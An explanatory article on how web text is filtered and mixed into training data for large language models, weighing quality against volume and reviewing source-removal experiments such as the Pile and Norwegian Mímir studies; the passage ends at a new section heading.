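# Which internet text is most valuable for training large language models, and when quality matters more than volume

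## How web text becomes training data, and what quality, freshness and noise mean

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, most of it from the web. These collections include news stories, forum threads, encyclopedia articles, books, blogs, scientific papers, computer code and a lot of advertising copy. Model builders have to decide how much of each to include and how much of the web to discard first. Researchers disagree about which sources are most useful for training, and about whether a smaller amount of good text works better than as much text as possible. They disagree partly because they use the word "quality" for three different measurements, and the same page can score high on one and low on another.

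### How a model learns from text

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word such as "water" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) counted 2,318 billion words and 3,059 billion tokens in the open English training corpus of the same name, or about four tokens for every three words.

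In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through such a corpus and predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in that context. Nobody labels the text or marks what is important in it. A model that has stored the name of the French capital will predict the end of "The capital of France is" better than one that has not, and the model learns grammar, tone, arithmetic and spelling mistakes for the same reason.

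Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, so lower is better. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a whole text is the average over all its tokens. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), random guessing has a loss of about 10.8 with the vocabulary used, or a roughly 1 in 50,000 chance of picking the correct token. The best model in the paper's smallest set of experiments reached 3.37, or about 1 in 29 on a typical token. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss (about 29 for that model).

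Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens and got 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A token requires the same compute whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a spam page, so when compute is fixed, every spam token takes the place of another token. If the text runs out before the compute does, the developer can train on it again, and each full pass is called an epoch.

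A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. Li and colleagues used 53 tasks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

### From web page to training mixture

Suppose somebody asks on a home-repair forum how to stop a dripping tap, and a plumber replies with correct instructions that are badly spelled and have no full stops.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, must first find this page. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of more than 250 billion pages collected since 2007. The large AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish how those crawlers choose pages. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites research showing that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites owned by institutions, so a small forum may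 start at a disadvantage.

The crawler saves HTML, the code behind the page, which includes menus, adverts and login buttons around the plumber's reply. An extraction program has to separate the text from the rest. Li and colleagues ran the same pages through three extraction methods and found that two dedicated programs beat Common Crawl's ready-made text by at least 2.5 points on their main benchmark average. That is a sizable gain for a step that involves no judgment about content.

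Soldaini and colleagues then kept a page only if a language classifier scored it at 0.5 or more for English, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. They also deleted paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus, which removed about 70% of paragraphs. By this point the archive had shrunk from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

The next step was to remove duplicates. A forum page may appear in the archive several times because the crawler revisited it in later months or another site copied it. Removing repeated addresses cut 53.2% of the documents, and removing identical texts at different addresses cut 14.9% of those left.

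Filters, the rules or trained classifiers that determine which documents stay, came next. One rule in Dolma deletes every paragraph that does not end in a punctuation mark. It flagged 22.7% of characters, and it would delete the plumber's reply but keep the question. Classifiers for hateful and sexual content removed another 5.5% to 7.3%. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that the filters overlapped very little in what they removed, which meant that combining them removed far more text than any one filter would alone.

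Other pipelines are much stricter. In a random sample of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues found that an English filter alone kept 28.2% of tokens, while a fuller set of rules modeled on the RefinedWeb dataset kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, the recipe from *DataComp-LM*, removes more duplicates and adds a quality classifier, and it kept only 2.1%.

Finally, developers combine the surviving web pages with text from other sources into a mixture, defined by the share of training tokens that each source, topic or format supplies. These shares need not be proportional to the amount of text available. For example, a developer can increase Wikipedia's share by including the same articles several times.

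### Three measures of quality

Many filters measure quality as resemblance to text that the developer already trusts. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish this trusted text from ordinary web pages, then scores each page by how likely it is to belong to the trusted set. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and an earlier web collection as the trusted text for GPT-3, while Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites as references for LLaMA. The trusted text for DCLM-Baseline includes answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Longpre and colleagues stress that "quality" here means a classifier's output, which may not match a human reader's judgment, and add that a good Reddit post does not look like a good academic paper.

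Quality can also mean a rating assigned by a model. To build FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational subset of the web, a large model first graded sample pages from 0 to 5. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a second for material that is relevant but superficial or disorganized. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from the school curriculum, the fourth something like a grade-school textbook chapter, and the fifth a page perfectly suited to teaching children. Taken literally, this scale would rank a primary-school worksheet above a graduate textbook. A much smaller classifier was then trained to predict the grades, because grading the whole web with the large model would cost too much.

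Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three master's students rate each of 100 pages on the same scale, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the classifier's. The study used pages on which the classifier was easiest to sway, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Quality can also be measured by how much a dataset raises benchmark scores after training, regardless of how the text looks. Li and colleagues kept the model, training code and number of tokens fixed, changed only the dataset, and compared the resulting scores. This method comes closest to measuring what developers care about, but it measures whole datasets rather than single pages, requires a training run each time, and gives results that depend on the benchmark's tasks. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality had only limited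 value for identifying the text that raised scores.

The plumber's reply could score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. A classifier built on Wikipedia would probably score it low, while one built on "Explain Like I'm Five" might score it high. It would get a point or two on the school-oriented rating. A dataset full of such replies might well improve a model's answers about everyday physical tasks without improving its exam results.

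Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked a model to rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia without adding or dropping facts. The educational score of one page, a chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea, rose from 0.52 to 2.76, close to the usual cut-off of 3, although both versions tell the reader exactly as much about the tea. Across 100,000 pages, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages moved from a score of 2 or below to one that would pass the filter. The rating therefore depends a good deal on style. Soldaini and colleagues sorted their web pages into groups with high, middle and low similarity to Wikipedia. Rules against malformed and boilerplate text removed about the same proportion of each group, so those rules don't detect distance from Wikipedia.

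### Why loss and benchmark scores can rank datasets differently

Most studies compare datasets by loss or by benchmark scores, and the two measures can rank datasets differently. Li and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and found that RefinedWeb, which comes entirely from Common Crawl, gave higher benchmark scores than Dolma, which adds Wikipedia, books and papers. Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models, measured loss on text from hundreds of sources, and found that Dolma gave lower loss than RefinedWeb, which did poorly. The model sizes differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but the result is what one would expect from how the two measures work.

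Loss is measured on every token of the test text, including names, formatting, slang and turns of phrase, so a model gets a low loss by having trained on similar text. A test set that gives equal weight to many kinds of source therefore favors a corpus that contains many kinds. A multiple-choice benchmark only measures whether the model ranks the right answer first, so a model that is bad at imitating forum slang can still answer factual questions correctly.

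In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) filtered web text by its resemblance to various trusted sets and trained models of 350 million parameters on the results. They then measured the models' accuracy on a set of school science questions and their loss on the trusted text. As the filter grew stricter, accuracy generally rose, while loss fell at first and then, for most trusted sets, rose again. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

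The reason lies in what the classifier computes. For a page *x*, an ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two *p* terms are the probabilities of finding such a page in the trusted set and in the ordinary web collection. The score is high when a page is common in the trusted set *and* rare on the web. Trusted documents that happen to look like ordinary web pages therefore have little influence on the selection. When Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the part that most resembled the science questions, which explains why the benchmark improved while the average loss did not.

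Loss is also misleading when researchers use it to judge single documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) compares the worst pages that each filter removed from a European Portuguese corpus with pages that survived. Pages that failed general quality rules were harder for existing models to predict than the surviving pages, but pages that failed the repetition rule were easier, because a line that has already appeared many times is easy to predict.

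### Freshness and signal-to-noise ratio

Freshness is the gap in time between a training text and the material the model later handles. Longpre and colleagues measured its effect by training otherwise identical models on snapshots from different years and testing them on tasks whose dates were known. Scores dropped when the test material was newer than the training text, and also when it was older. This suggests that training text works best when it is close in date to the material the model handles, so a corpus from 2026 is not necessarily the best one for questions about 2015.

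The newest date in a corpus is a poor guide to the age of the rest. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection, four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union. But it dates the company's crawled pages from about March 2013 to May 2026 and does not break them down by year. Text can also be much older than its collection date, as when a crawler saves a 2009 forum thread in 2026.

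Signal-to-noise ratio, a term from engineering, is the amount of text worth learning from relative to the amount that is not. Measuring it requires a definition of noise. If noise means paragraphs that recur across many pages, Dolma's raw web text had about three paragraphs of possible signal for every seven of noise. Researchers can also set the ratio directly in an experiment. Mohri and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages with up to eight times as much text whose words they had shuffled. At the highest noise level, only about a tenth of the pages were intact.

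Even then the label is debatable, because a page with its words shuffled still has "France" and "Paris" on it together, and a model can learn from that. The ratio of signal to noise is also separate from how well a page is written. The plumber's reply has spelling mistakes but nearly all of its content is useful, while a tidy product page may contain almost nothing that a thousand other pages lack. Each study sets its own definition of "junk" and "noise", so two studies that both report on junk text may have tested quite different things.

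### Quality or volume

Supporters of strict selection argue that, because compute is limited and every token uses the same amount, developers should train on the tokens a model learns most from. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion heavily filtered tokens and reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. They also found that datasets ranked in much the same order in small experiments as in larger ones, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98, which would let developers choose their text with little compute before scaling up. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, also supports careful selection, arguing that errors in the training text carry over into a model's output and that a small, carefully selected corpus can rival a much larger and noisier one.

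Supporters of volume point to how much text filters discard. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, or some 20 trillion for a trillion parameters. The filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its source pool, and Mohri and colleagues argue that repeating those tokens does not make up the difference. In their experiments on small samples of Common Crawl, unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, if the model was large enough. They conclude that unfiltered text works best with enough compute, and they project that the full 240 trillion tokens may overtake filtered versions at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. If they are right, the ranking of datasets in a small experiment can reverse in a large one.

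### What published mixtures contain

Sources differ enormously in size, which limits how much a training set can favor one over another. Soldaini and colleagues report the following composition for Dolma. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Source | Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 2,479 | 81% | 660 |
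| GitHub | code | 411 | 13% | 2,000 |
| Reddit | social media | 89 | 2.9% | 240 |
| Semantic Scholar | scientific papers | 70 | 2.3% | 1,800 |
| Project Gutenberg | books | 6.0 | 0.2% | 107,000 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopedic | 4.3 | 0.1% | 690 |

Reddit supplies about twenty times as much of Dolma's text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks, even though Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes. A developer would have to train on the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text for about 21 epochs to make it 3% of a corpus this size. The book total is small because Dolma includes only public-domain books and leaves out a larger collection that was the subject of copyright lawsuits. The web total is limited to 2,479 billion tokens because the team downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as it needed.

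Developers have weighted these sources very differently. Google's BERT, from 2018, was trained on 76% Wikipedia and 24% books, according to Longpre and colleagues. A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-2 entirely on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using their votes as a rough test of whether a page was worth reading. GPT-3 got 82% of its text from the web, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues list Google's later LaMDA and PaLM at 50% dialogue (forums, social media and conversations), with web pages at only 24% and 28%. Meta's LaMA used 82% web text and 2% dialogue. Successful models have used quite different mixes of sources, but they also differ in size, code and compute, so the mixes alone do not show which source contributed most to their success.

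No such breakdown exists for the leading models of 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found them most secretive about training data and compute. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, Anthropic scored zero on both the size of its data and its composition by domain, after calling the information proprietary.

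New laws have changed this only a little. California has required a high-level summary of training data since 1 January 2026, and Orr describes the first disclosures as broad and vague. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union requires a summary on a standard form, where companies give sizes in wide bands and the level of detail varies to protect trade secrets. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. It named a single public dataset, Common Crawl, and listed the types of site it crawls, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same band, also names Common Crawl, and mentions some physical texts the company acquired. Neither company discloses what share of its data came from each source.

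AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by an Irish research group, lists 80 such summaries and 46 models that lack one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus get As. No company had named the specific websites it crawls, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Outsiders cannot find out whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on more text from Reddit than from Wikipedia. Most public evidence about a source's value comes instead from researchers who train much smaller models on open text, where they can remove a source and see what changes.

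## Experiments that remove or add one source

An ablation is an experiment that changes one ingredient of training. To test a source, researchers can remove it from a large mixture or add it to a mixture that lacks it. Neither design measures the source's value in general, because the model also learns from the other sources in the mixture and the result depends on what the researchers test afterwards.

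### Removing nine groups of text from the Pile

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to test the effects of the age, filtering and sources of training text. To test sources, they used the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources, which they sorted into nine groups that a developer might choose to license or crawl. They trained one model on the whole Pile and nine more on the Pile with a different group removed each time.

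According to the paper, every model of this size trained for 88,064 steps, each with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens in total. When a group was removed, the model trained on more of the remaining text instead. Each removal therefore compares a source with slightly more of everything else, and the score will barely change if the replacement text is about as useful.

The team then fine-tuned each model, training it further to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They scored each model on 27 question-answering datasets in seven categories, such as biomedical and common-sense questions. The table gives the average change in score relative to the model trained on the whole Pile. The last column divides each loss by the share of text removed.

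| Group removed | Share of data removed | Change in average score | Loss per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8% | 0.18 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7% | 0.39 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from popular Reddit posts) | 6.9% | −1.4% | 0.20 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 14.9% | −1.2% | 0.08 |
| Legal text and patents | 9.0% | −0.6% | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3% | 0.14 |
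| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1% | 0.01 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2% | no loss |
| Social text | 1.2% | +0.4% | no loss |

Common Crawl mattered most in total, as expected for the largest group. Relative to size, books mattered most, at about 0.39 (2.7 ÷ 6.9), roughly twice the figure for OpenWeb (1.4 ÷ 6.9) or Common Crawl (4.8 ÷ 26.9). Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should collect more books and more varied web pages.

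However, the lead for books depends on the measure of size. A list of the Pile's contents elsewhere in the paper puts books at 118 of 825 gigabytes, or 14.3%, about double their share in the table above. With those sizes, the loss per percentage point is nearly equal for books (0.19), OpenWeb (0.18) and Common Crawl (0.17). Wikipedia, at 6 gigabytes, would rank first with 0.41, based on a 0.3% change in score. The team removed duplicates before training, which could explain some of the difference between the two sets of sizes.

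Even with agreed sizes, dividing the effect of removing a source by the share removed assumes that every percentage point of the source is worth the same. A model probably learns more from the first few billion tokens of a source than from the last few billion, which would make small groups look better per point than large ones. A fair comparison would require removing equal amounts of text from each group, but Longpre and colleagues deliberately kept the natural sizes because a developer cannot obtain as much Wikipedia as web text.

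### How much of the difference is chance

Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, a limitation they acknowledge. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the text in random order, so two runs on identical text finish with different scores. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, including versions of Dolma without Reddit, without code, without mathematics and code, and without Flan, a collection of instruction examples. They repeated the largest runs, at 1 billion parameters, three times each. For some datasets, the scores of repeat runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times as large, so it could be nearly 3 points.

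The category scores in the Pile experiment look noisy, although an average over 27 datasets is steadier than a score on one task. The social group, made up of subtitles, emails, chat logs, Hacker News posts and European Parliament proceedings, was only 1.2% of the text. Removing it lowered scores on web questions by 3.7% and raised scores on academic questions by 3.5%. Old emails and subtitles seem unlikely to make a model so much worse at academic questions.

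The nine comparisons also share a single baseline, the model trained on the whole Pile. If that model happened to score high in some category, all nine removals would look harmful there. All nine did lower the scores on web questions and common-sense questions, including the removal of legal text (by 2.9% and 2.6%). Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence that variety helps, and recommend including as many sources as possible. But a baseline that scored high by chance would produce much the same pattern, and only repeat runs could distinguish the two explanations.

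The finding for Common Crawl is more secure. It was the only group whose removal lowered scores in all seven categories, and removing it caused the largest average drop. The evidence for books is also reasonably good, since removing them lowered scores more than removing groups two or three times as large. The differences among the bottom five groups are too small to rank them.

### What the tests could detect

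Removing books lowered scores by 6.5% on common-sense questions and 6.3% on web questions, but raised them by 1.0% on the one dataset about books. Longpre and colleagues suggest that books and web pages help because they cover so many topics. This is plausible, but no experiment in the study varied the range of topics while keeping the source and amount of text the same.

Code and mathematics made up almost a fifth of the Pile, and removing them changed the average by 0.1%. None of the 27 datasets tests whether a model can write a program, so the experiment could only detect an indirect benefit from code. The Pile results therefore don't justify leaving code out of the training data for a model that has to write programs.

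Wikipedia was at a similar disadvantage, because the model pretrained without it still learned from Wikipedia-based examples in fine-tuning, as all the others did. Many of the 27 datasets also supply a passage that contains the answer, so the model has to read well but doesn't need to remember the fact. Such a test probably underrates any source that mainly contributes facts.

The table has no row for news because the Pile doesn't group news separately. Its newspaper articles are scattered through Common Crawl and OpenWeb, so the experiment gives no separate estimate of their value.

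### Adding newspapers and books to a Norwegian model

The best public evidence on newspapers comes from Norway. In late 2023, organizations representing the country's publishers asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their works. The Ministry of Culture and Equality told the National Library to find out how much difference those works make, and the library started a project called Mímir with two universities. The library had already digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published there, and the publishers consented to the research.

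de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, report the results from 17 models of 7 billion parameters. They first built two datasets. The base set has 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, code, and books and newspapers that are free to use. The extended set has 82 billion words and adds the books and newspapers that publishers control. The team trained a model from scratch on each set for 64,000 steps, or about 268 billion tokens.

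To separate the effects of the different kinds of text, they then trained nine copies of the finished base model, each for another 10,000 steps (about 42 billion tokens) on a different selection of the publishers' material. The total score adds up results for nine skills covering 28 tasks. The table shows four of the skills and the gain in total score, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

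| Model | Norwegian language | Translation | News summaries | Variation and readability | Total score | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.3 | 41.6 | 32.5 | 59.7 | 414.0 | |
| Extended | 47.6 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 60.9 | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, then nonfiction and newspapers | 54.5 | 40.5 | 30.8 | 61.1 | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Base, then newspapers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 29.3 | 60.9 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
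| Base, then nonfiction books | 52.5 | 38.9 | 29.5 | 60.1 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| Base, then translated books | 43.6 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 62.2 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction books | 41.2 | 37.3 | 28.4 | 64.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |

In the paper's results, adding newspapers raised the score by 6.37%, nonfiction books by 3.22% and the two together by 6.52%, while adding fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The model trained on translated books also scored below the base model in the detailed results, although the paper describes fiction as the only addition that lowered the score. Many translated books may be novels, which would give the two losses a common cause.

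#### Extra training steps

The base model stopped at 64,000 steps and the nine copies continued to 74,000. The paper reports no model that trained for the extra 10,000 steps on more of the base text, so part of each gain could come from longer training. Longer training alone is not enough to produce a gain, because the fiction model had the same extra steps and got worse. The nine copies all trained for equally long, so they can be compared with each other, and the newspaper model finished almost 8% above the fiction model.

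The extended model was trained for exactly as many steps as the base model and still scored 6.73% higher. But the publishers' books and newspapers account for only about 27 billion of its 42 billion extra words. To keep the balance between Norwegian and other languages, the team also added more foreign web text, Wikipedia articles and code, and some of the gain may come from these additions. Because it had more text, the extended model also made only about two passes over its data, compared with the base model's three.

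A developer would normally blend a new source into the mixture, but here the last seventh of training used only the selected text, such as newspapers or novels. All nine copies became worse at reading comprehension and at summarizing news, while the extended model, which trained on the full mixture, improved at both. The losses may therefore reflect the narrow range of text at the end of training more than the quality of the books. The subsets also differed in size. Based on the paper's estimate of how many passes the main runs made, the fiction model went through its 5.3 billion words four or five times, and the newspaper model went through its 9 billion words two or three times.

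#### Whether the tests favored newspapers

Most of the newspaper model's gain came from Norwegian language, where its score rose by 52%, and translation, where it rose by 27%. The language score comes from tests of comma placement, grammatical correction and idioms, so training on billions of words of professionally edited Norwegian should improve it. Nonfiction books also raised the language score by a large amount, so the improvement seems to come more from edited prose in general than from news in particular. The score for summarization, the only skill the team measured directly on news articles, fell by a tenth after training on newspapers.

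Adding newspapers alone raised the translation score from 41.6 to 52.9, but every other addition lowered it, including the three that combined newspapers with books. This could be an effect of the mix or a quirk of one training run. Without translation, the gain over the base model is 4.0% for newspapers and 4.3% for nonfiction books, so the apparent advantage of newspapers over nonfiction disappears. Without the Norwegian-language tests, newspapers gain only 1.7% and nonfiction loses 0.2%.

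After these adjustments, nonfiction and newspapers together still beat the base model, by 7.5% without translation and by 2.9% without the language tests. Fiction stays slightly below the base model in both cases. The newspaper archive was clearly useful for a developer who wants a model to write correct Norwegian. There is much less evidence that it made the model more knowledgeable, because the world knowledge score rose only from 41.1 to 41.6 after the newspapers were added.

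#### What fiction contributed

Fiction lowered the total score, but the fiction model scored highest of all the models on variation and readability (64.3, against 59.7 for the base model), which covers repetition and the length of sentences and words. It also beat the base model on sentiment, common-sense reasoning and Norwegian language, and beat the newspaper model on common sense by 41.4 to 37.8. Its total fell because it scored lower on truthfulness and fairness, reading comprehension, world knowledge, summarization and translation.

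The 28 tasks include no story writing, no questions about plot and no test of dialogue or description, and de la Rosa and colleagues name this as a gap for future work. Their result is good evidence that novels are a poor choice for the last stage of training if the model will be used to answer exam questions and translate sentences. This is consistent with the finding from the Pile that books helped, because the Pile's book group mixes fiction with nonfiction and its models were trained on books alongside everything else.

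### Reweighting sources and testing them alone

Researchers can also change how much of a source a model sees rather than remove it. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, a 2024 study from the chip company NVIDIA, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues divided their English text into web pages (889 billion tokens), news (94 billion), conversation, mainly from Reddit (59 billion), books (35 billion), scientific text (33 billion) and a miscellaneous group that includes Wikipedia (109 billion). They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens with different weights for these sources.

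The best method, UniMax, gives every dataset an equal share of the training tokens, except where a dataset is too small to fill its share within a set number of epochs. With a limit of one epoch, it averaged 67.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 65.9 for weights that engineers had chosen by their sense of quality and 65.6 for DoReMi, an automatic method that gave most of the weight to web pages. Parmar and colleagues also found that limits of two and four epochs did slightly worse, probably because the team had plenty of new text and gained little from repeats.

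The result suggests that smaller sources such as news, books and papers should make up more than their natural share of a mixture. But the advantage over the hand-chosen weights is only 1.3 points, and the weights of all the sources changed at once. Every model in the comparison was trained on both news and books, so the experiment doesn't measure the separate value of either.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, such as research papers, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates and old books. To compare the sources, the team trained a separate model on each one that could supply 28 billion tokens with fewer than four repeats. They then raised or lowered each source's weight in the final mixture according to how well its model scored. They did not test the smaller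 sources this way, and assumed they were high quality. These rough weights worked as well as weights chosen by an automatic method.

Training on one source at a time identifies text that is broadly useful by itself, but it can miss specialized text that helps only as part of a mixture. A model trained only on patents will do poorly on everyday questions, although including some patents in a broad mixture might still teach it engineering terms that no other source contains.

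The Common Pile has almost no commercial journalism, recent trade books or personal blogs, so training on it works as a very large removal test. Kandpal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on this mixture and on several others, with the same number of tokens. The openly licensed text gave the best scores on MMLU and on a set of school science questions, ahead of FineWeb, a well-filtered web dataset. It did much worse than FineWeb on three tests of everyday reasoning: HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a scene), PIQA (physical tasks) and CommonsenseQA. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

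This agrees well with the Pile experiment, which used two of the same tests in its common-sense category. Removing Common Crawl lowered common-sense scores by 8.0%, the largest drop in any category from removing any group. Papers, court decisions and encyclopedias seem to be enough for exam questions, while knowledge of everyday life comes largely from ordinary web pages. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens of the openly licensed text, beat comparable models trained on unlicensed text on more than half of the benchmarks. It also fell behind on HellaSwag and PIQA, as the smaller model had.

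### Tests of sources in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments often test text that developers have prepared for a purpose. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a collection of mostly permissively licensed text and reports the effect of removing either the web pages or the instruction data, which covers worked reasoning, mathematics and examples of following instructions. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the full mixture solved 47% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, compared with 41% without web pages and 3% without instruction data. The average over all tests also fell much further without instruction data than without web pages.

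The instruction data contains worked problems like those in GSM8K, and apparently little else in the collection does, so nothing could replace it. This does not mean that web pages are nearly worthless. Kandpal and colleagues saw far less effect when they removed the task-like datasets from the Common Pile. Scores hardly changed except on HellaSwag, but none of their tests measured mathematics or instruction-following.

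Developers now do much of this testing in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining in which the model trains on text selected to strengthen particular skills. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, lists the sources in a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. At least 19% of the mix is synthetic mathematics (text that other models wrote or rewrote), and 10% is code from an educational collection.

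The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one team chooses sources for such a mix. For each candidate, the team trains a smaller model for a shorter time on 50% text from the mixture used in the last large run and 50% from the new source. Keeping the old text lets the team check the model's general abilities and notice when a source improves one skill but damages another. This is an advantage over the Norwegian design, which removed the old text completely. The team also made its training deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same run. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can find the exact batch of text responsible, inspect it, and write a filter for the problem.

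A source that makes up half of the mixture in a test may end up as only 2% of the final mixture. It might help at 2% but do harm at 50%, through repetition or by crowding out other text. Rankings from small trial runs can also be wrong. Magnusson and colleagues found that a ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. They had no larger models to check against, so the error rate for a jump to hundreds of billions of parameters is unknown.

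### Why duplicated text looks worthless in a removal test

Suppose a test covers 100 facts, of which an encyclopedia contains 80 and a large web crawl contains 90, with 75 in both. A model that learns everything in both sources learns 95 of the facts. Removing the encyclopedia reduces that total by 5, while removing the crawl reduces it by 15. The encyclopedia looks almost worthless by this measure, even though a model trained on it alone would learn 80 facts.

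In general, if *V* is the score that a set of sources produces, a removal test measures

V(all sources) − V(all sources except this one),

while an addition test measures

V(starting mixture + this source) − V(starting mixture).

Both kinds of experiment measure the value of a source given the other text present, and their answers differ because that other text differs. One could instead average a source's contribution over every possible combination of the others, which is how the Shapley value in game theory divides a joint payoff. In the example, this gives the encyclopedia 42.5 facts and the crawl 52.5. For the nine groups in the Pile, it would require training 511 models, one for each combination (2⁹ − 1), and the Norwegian project needed 270,000 hours of processor time for just 17 models.

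The Pile results show this kind of overlap. Removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web, OpenWeb and book groups already contain a lot of academic material, so little is lost when the papers are removed. The small loss of 0.3% from removing Wikipedia probably has a similar cause, since other websites constantly copy and paraphrase its articles. The seven losses minus the two small gains add up to only 10.5%, but removing all nine groups would leave no training text, so the separate removals don't account for most of what the model learned.

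The Norwegian project found the same effect when it continued training an existing model. The team started two models from Mistral 7B, which had been trained on undisclosed and mainly English text, and trained one on the base set and the other on the extended set. The extended set's advantage was 0.6%, down from 6.7% when models were trained from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the extra text may matter less once a model has already been trained on a great deal of text, or that Mistral's training data may already have included similar material. If the second explanation is right, the publishers' works look unimportant in this test partly because Mistral had already been trained on text like them.

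This problem especially affects newspapers. When Parmar and colleagues classified pages from more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, the three most common types were news articles, blogs, and the websites of organizations and individuals. A developer who drops a licensed news archive but keeps the crawl has removed only part of the news. The model can still learn about an election from other papers, blogs that discuss the reporting, and pages that quote it. Removing the archive would have a larger effect on the model's knowledge of facts that nobody repeated elsewhere, such as the proceedings of a local council, but general benchmarks seldom test those.

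The right experiment therefore depends on the decision it will inform. A developer considering one more archive needs to know what it adds to the text already collected, and a test that blends the archive into that text measures this fairly directly. Measuring what newspapers as a whole have contributed requires removing all news together, including copies and summaries on other sites. Removing one newspaper at a time and adding up the losses would give a total close to zero, even if removing them all would make the model much worse.

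## Experiments that reweight kinds of web page

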